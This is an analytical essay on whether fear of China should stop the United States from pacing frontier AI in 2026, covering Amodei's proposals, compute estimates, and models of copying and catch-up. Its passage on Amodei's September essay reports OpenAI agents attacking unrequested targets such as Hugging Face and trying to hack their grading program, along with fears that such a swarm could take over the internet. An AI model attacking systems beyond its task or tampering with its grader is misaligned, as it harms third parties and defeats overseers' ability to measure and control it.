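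Even if Beijing changed its policy, China would need years to build factories that could match the American supply of chips. Beijing could order companies to pool the chips they already have within months, but other countries would probably notice that, or a sudden end to open releases, before China gained much from either. This is a reason to keep watching rather than to assume that the race has already started.

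Companies could also race without orders from the state. The United States is not in a national race by the four signs either, because its compute belongs to competing companies and the government does not direct their research. Rendall and colleagues add that allowing Nvidia to sell H200s to China was inconsistent with racing. Yet American companies are trying to build AGI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes simultaneous races among a handful of companies and between the superpowers. If DeepSeek or Alibaba came close to superintelligence for commercial reasons, the danger of an accident would be much the same as if Xi had ordered the work.

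China might also matter a great deal even if it isn't trying to be first. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, describes AI knowledge as "leaky" because others rapidly copy and distill it. Suppose China can reproduce every American advance six months later. If the United States hurries and reaches AGI at the start of 2029 instead of 2030, China reaches it in mid-2029 instead of mid-2030. Hurrying would bring AGI forward by a year in both countries and leave the American lead at six months.

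That lead could still be decisive if the first AGI improved itself too fast for anyone to copy it in time. But a rival that follows by copying is a reason to protect models from theft and distillation, and little reason to rush.

The American belief in a race may also be making one more likely. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by describing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That is only one remark, but Rendall and colleagues also worry that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

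## The 2026 debate on slowing American AI and the fear of losing to China

Whether China is racing became a practical question in 2026, when people inside American AI companies began asking for a way to slow down. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing, frontier AI. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) identifies three claims in the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks.

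Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors. An incident at OpenAI also alarmed him. A swarm of the company's AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet.

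He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that those countries' governments try to coordinate with China. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably.

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible law. Its most specific limit on speed is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

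Republican leaders answered the September essay within days. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because, he said, "China will overlap us" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He wanted the companies to lead on safety and warned that the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate. President Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

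Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made his best-known remark on the subject, that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, at an event reported on 8 September. Amodei's essay, which appeared a few days later, cites him with approval. Bessent answered Amodei in October. According to Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026), he criticized alarmism without solutions and said that AI companies must own their risks, but he also planned to propose a system for warning China about AI incidents. By November, ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports, the American and Chinese governments had set up a dialogue on superintelligence that covers model testing and communication about serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow down.

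These officials feared that China would get ahead if the United States slowed down, but none of them said it was already ahead. Trump said the United States was ahead, and Bessent had argued in June that China was willing to talk about AI only because the United States was leading. Their forecast about a slowdown is harder to check than a count of missiles because nobody has tried the policy.

### The argument against slowing, premise by premise

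The case against a slowdown needs four claims to be true:

1. China is close behind.
2. China would not slow down if the United States did.
3. China would then overtake the United States.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk that slowing down would avoid.

Most careful estimates put released Chinese models three to eight months behind American ones, which is fairly good evidence that China is close. In November the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution article. But he also said the United States had about seven times as much compute, which could leave China far behind in the means of improving its models even if their current quality is close.

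There is less evidence that China would refuse to slow down. Beijing has agreed to talk but not to slow down, and Washington has not agreed to slow down either. China's published policies do not look like an attempt to reach superintelligence as fast as possible, so its pace may depend partly on what American companies do. The best objection to the fear that China would keep going is that it might slow down whether it wanted to or not, because American companies would be producing less for Chinese companies to copy.

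Whether China would overtake the United States depends on how long a slowdown lasted and how strict it was. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains why clever methods rarely let a lab with little compute catch up. If rivals with more compute can use the same methods, a tenfold gap in compute still leaves the lab just as far behind. To catch up, it needs methods that help it much more than they help its rivals. The American lead in compute would matter less, however, if a slowdown stopped American companies from using that compute for research.

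Many safety rules would not amount to a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' specific demands might cost companies 1 or 2 percent, while the United States has about ten times China's compute. Even if a rule used 2 percent of American compute, the advantage would fall only from 10 times to 9.8 times. Johnson's argument may therefore be sound against a long moratorium but a poor reason to reject mandatory tests.

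The claim that a Chinese lead would be worse is the hardest to test. Amodei argued that Chinese projects would risk the loss of control that American companies were "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided it, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Situational Awareness' earlier essay *The Free World Must Prevail* similarly warns that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world.

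Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country can lead on benchmarks and trail in robotics, manufacturing or energy, and drones need factories as well as software. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control while assuming that the same AI will obey the Chinese government.

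The contradiction is smaller than Bauschard suggests, because Amodei does mention the chance that China would lose control. His claim that American companies are carefully preventing such failures is weaker, since the incident that worried him happened at one of them. In the US government's tests, DeepSeek's models had much weaker safeguards than American ones, which supports his view that a Chinese lead would carry more risk. But those tests concerned misuse by customers, not agents that break out on their own.

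Much of the disagreement over slowing down depends on how likely China is to overtake. Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 20 to 15 percent but raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 10 percentage points. Slowing down is then the better choice only if a Chinese lead would be less than half as bad as losing control. For Bessent, who said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, it would be the wrong choice. But if the slowdown raised the chance of a Chinese lead by only 2 points, it would be the better choice even for someone who considered the two outcomes equally bad.

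### Forethought's case that the United States can afford it

In October, Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought examined whether pacing AI would make the United States lose its lead. He took for granted that pacing would make AI safer. He would, for example, cap the compute that companies use for frontier research while letting them continue to sell and use AI. He thinks the United States could do this and keep its lead because its main advantage is in compute, not research.

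His estimate starts from the 3.5-fold advantage in compute that a leading American company has over a Chinese counterpart. A common way to convert compute into research speed is to assume that speed is proportional to compute raised to some power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, four times the compute doubles the speed, and 3.5 times the compute gives

√3.5 ≈ 1.87,

which matches Parrack's figure of about 1.9. If the power were 0.3, the American company would be only about 1.5 times as fast, and if it were 0.7, about 2.4 times. All these figures assume that the two companies have equally good models to help with the research.

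If both companies now use the same share of their compute for research, the American company could match its Chinese rival's speed with 29 percent (1 ÷ 3.5) of the research compute it uses today. Parrack also suggests using twice as much as the rival. That would take 57 percent of the current amount, make research about 1.4 times as fast as the rival's, and free the other 43 percent for safety and security.

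Parrack also calculates that if China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for running its models. With Chinese compute set at 1 and American at 9, the ratio is (9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17. This assumes that the United States matches the Chinese effort only once. If four competing American companies each matched it, the ratio would be 14, which hardly weakens his point. He also converts the ratio into several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker, but this is less certain, because carrying out one successful cyberattack can be much easier than guarding every possible target.

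Parrack adds that a slower pace might not delay progress overall. OpenAI had lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, and had notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A company that works at 85 percent of full speed all year without setbacks makes slightly more progress than one that works at full speed but loses two months to them. This holds only if a slower pace prevents the setbacks, which Parrack presents as a possibility.

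He lists three ways his argument about compute could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. Suppose the leading Chinese company has 20 percent of its country's compute. An American company with 3.5 times as much would have the equivalent of 70 percent of the Chinese total. A pooled Chinese program would then have about 1.4 times the American company's compute and could do research about 1.2 times as fast, despite the nine-to-one national ratio in America's favor. China has shown little sign of pooling so far. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between American companies are legally difficult, so they would probably need the government's help to pool their own compute.

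Export controls might also fail. If Chinese companies doubled their compute, the American company's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, and its research would be only 1.3 times as fast as theirs.

The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. This seems the most serious of the three in practice, because analysts disagree about how large the lead is. Suppose the government slowed American companies by six months because it trusted the estimate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind. If the two-month estimate were right, the United States would fall behind unless the government noticed in time to let the companies speed up again.

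### The gap if America slowed down

Parrack's calculation compares the two countries' own research, but Chinese companies also learn from American ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the current lag matters less for pacing than what the lag would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, and the help Chinese researchers get from American models. They single out distillation because it may contribute a great deal and American companies could limit it.

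Gan (2026) models this distinction mathematically in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, while copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead and both sides advance 10 points a month, with 2 of the follower's points coming from its own research and 8 from copying. If the leader stops, the follower at first gains 10 points a month. But once it has closed half the gap, copying adds only 4 points a month, and near the end it has almost nothing left to copy.

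Let *u* be the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops. The time the follower needs to catch up is

current lag × (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*.

The table applies this formula to a rival that is six months behind.

| Share of the rival's progress that comes from copying | Months it needs to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|
| none | 6.0 |
| 20% | 6.7 |
| 50% | 8.3 |
| 80% | 12.1 |
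| 90% | 15.4 |

All five rivals would look equally close on today's benchmarks, but the United States could stop for more than twice as long against the last as against the first. An analyst who reported only the six-month lag would leave out the number that matters most for pacing.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead indefinitely as long as it still advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research alone. In the 60-point example, a leader that slowed from 10 points a month to 4 would never be overtaken, though its lead would shrink towards 15 points.

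Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress comes from copying. Gan's main example puts the share at 81 percent, but this is not independent evidence, because Gan calculated it to fit a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time taken from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Parrack's estimate implies a lower share. If an American company's research is 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese company's own research, and China has been keeping pace, copying supplies a little under half of the Chinese company's progress, and a six-month lead would last about eight months. The true share could be higher, because the Chinese company has weaker models to help with its research.

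*America First* suggests measuring how much each foreign model depends on the public capabilities of American ones. If the share is high, the United States acting alone might achieve nearly as much as a global agreement, though the essay calls this speculation. It adds that American companies could hold back releases while still improving their models internally. China would then have less to distill, but the smaller gap between public models could set off a false alarm that China was catching up.

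These calculations would not hold if a rival stole the trained parameters of an unreleased model, which could close the gap in a day. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that AI companies are not on track to defend themselves against a determined state. He considers the time to fix this one of the main benefits of pacing.

### A lead of months and a problem that may take years

The AI Futures Project shares Amodei's wish to slow down but thinks the American lead is far too short for the slowdown needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to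 race regardless, the group thinks American companies should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei's September essay has much the same difficulty. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he also wrote, as Bauschard reports, that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, and by most estimates that lead is less than a year. Unless copying makes the lead last much longer than it looks, gaining the extra time would require either an agreement or a larger lead.

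The measures Amodei has proposed are much smaller than that. The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay each would cause, as well as the delay from its own stricter proposal, which would cap the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes the cap.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing a main training run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
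| 14-day waiting period for every new model | about 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated |
| 60–90 day waiting period for every new model | about 2 months until AI research is fully automated |
| Capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 | about a year until AI progress becomes explosive |

These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts, and the milestones differ. But everything Amodei has specified would delay American AI by less than most estimates of the American lead. Fear of China is therefore a weak argument against those measures, though it may be a stronger one against a pause of several years. Larsen and Dean's cap could use up the whole lead, and they think even a year is most likely not enough to prevent a disaster.

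The two sides disagree mainly about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to control superintelligence.

In Gan's model, an agreement between the United States and China helps mainly by making a longer pause possible. In the main example, the chance of a disaster is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the United States alone stops for 12 months, and 27 percent if both stop for 12 months. The United States could not stop alone for longer without being overtaken, but a joint pause of 24 months would reduce the chance to 7 percent.

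These percentages come from assumptions about a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. One assumption is that the first country to complete its AI then makes the world safe from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79 percent, because the second country still completes its own AI with few precautions.

Both proposals also have drawbacks in the model. Rules that limit the use of new models for research, such as Amodei's waiting period, make the leader safer but can raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up and have very powerful AI too. An agreement to pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts, because compute keeps growing. A country that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats after two years needs fewer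 than six, which leaves less time to detect it and respond. In the example, cooperation can last about 19 months, while the AI Futures Project's preferred plan includes a pause of five years.

### Widening the lead, and how that looks from Beijing

Anthropic wants to lengthen the short American lead. In testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, its representative Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic later described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened export controls and disrupted distillation, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, the United States has failed to act and Chinese companies have caught up. Anthropic supports working with China on safety and thinks this is most likely to succeed if the American lead is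 large.

This makes some sense, because a leader with a bigger margin can take more precautions, as in the race models. Stopping distillation would slow China now and make a later American pause last longer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would also slow China, because China would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

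But China also has to respond to a growing American lead. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This is the security dilemma again, because a larger lead that Americans may see as extra time for safety may convince Chinese leaders that they have one last chance to act.

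Chinese critics can also object that pacing is a form of containment. The state-run Global Times suggested this in a September headline, which claimed that the American dispute over slowing down "is not real conflict". Amodei's plan gives them grounds for suspicion. He wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", and he would slow American companies only as much as they could without losing first place. In Gan's model, too, a joint pause freezes the gap between the two countries, so China would have to accept second place while it lasted.

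Bessent made this suspicion easier to hold. 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a hostile Chinese report on his June speech, quotes him as saying that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States must therefore stay ahead. The report contrasts this with the Chinese foreign ministry's call in May for the two countries to promote AI development and governance together. The ministry gave up nothing by saying this, and China could accuse the United States of containment to avoid limits it would dislike anyway. Still, a Chinese official who wanted an agreement would find it hard to defend one that American leaders described as a way to stay ahead.

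### Who gains from each estimate

People draw opposite conclusions from similar estimates of China's progress. Johnson and the AI Futures Project both think the United States could easily lose its lead, but Johnson concludes that it cannot slow down and the AI Futures Project concludes that it needs a treaty. Parrack argues that the American advantage in compute is large enough for the country to slow down, while Wang describes a similar advantage and wants Americans to overcome their fears and pull further ahead.

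The AI industry has often gained from making China look dangerous. Transformer reports that technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. It quotes Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety rules.

Anthropic's interests are more mixed. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and a slowdown could preserve its position at home. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed pacing, and argues that the industry should not regulate itself. Anthropic's case works best if the American lead is large enough to allow a slowdown but fragile enough to need stricter export controls. That is a fair description of the evidence, so Anthropic's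 interest in it is not a good reason to reject it.

Fear of China clearly affected what politicians were willing to consider in 2026. Johnson gave it as his reason for opposing a moratorium, although he might have opposed one anyway, and a moratorium would have been a new measure. Cases in which anyone dropped an existing safety step because of an estimate of Chinese progress are much harder to find. Neither the revocation of President Biden's AI order nor OpenAI's shorter safety tests can be clearly traced to such an estimate. Some precautions were increasing in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic admitted outside evaluators, OpenAI canceled a release over safety concerns, and the White House advocated embedded evaluators across the industry while insisting that the United States had to win.
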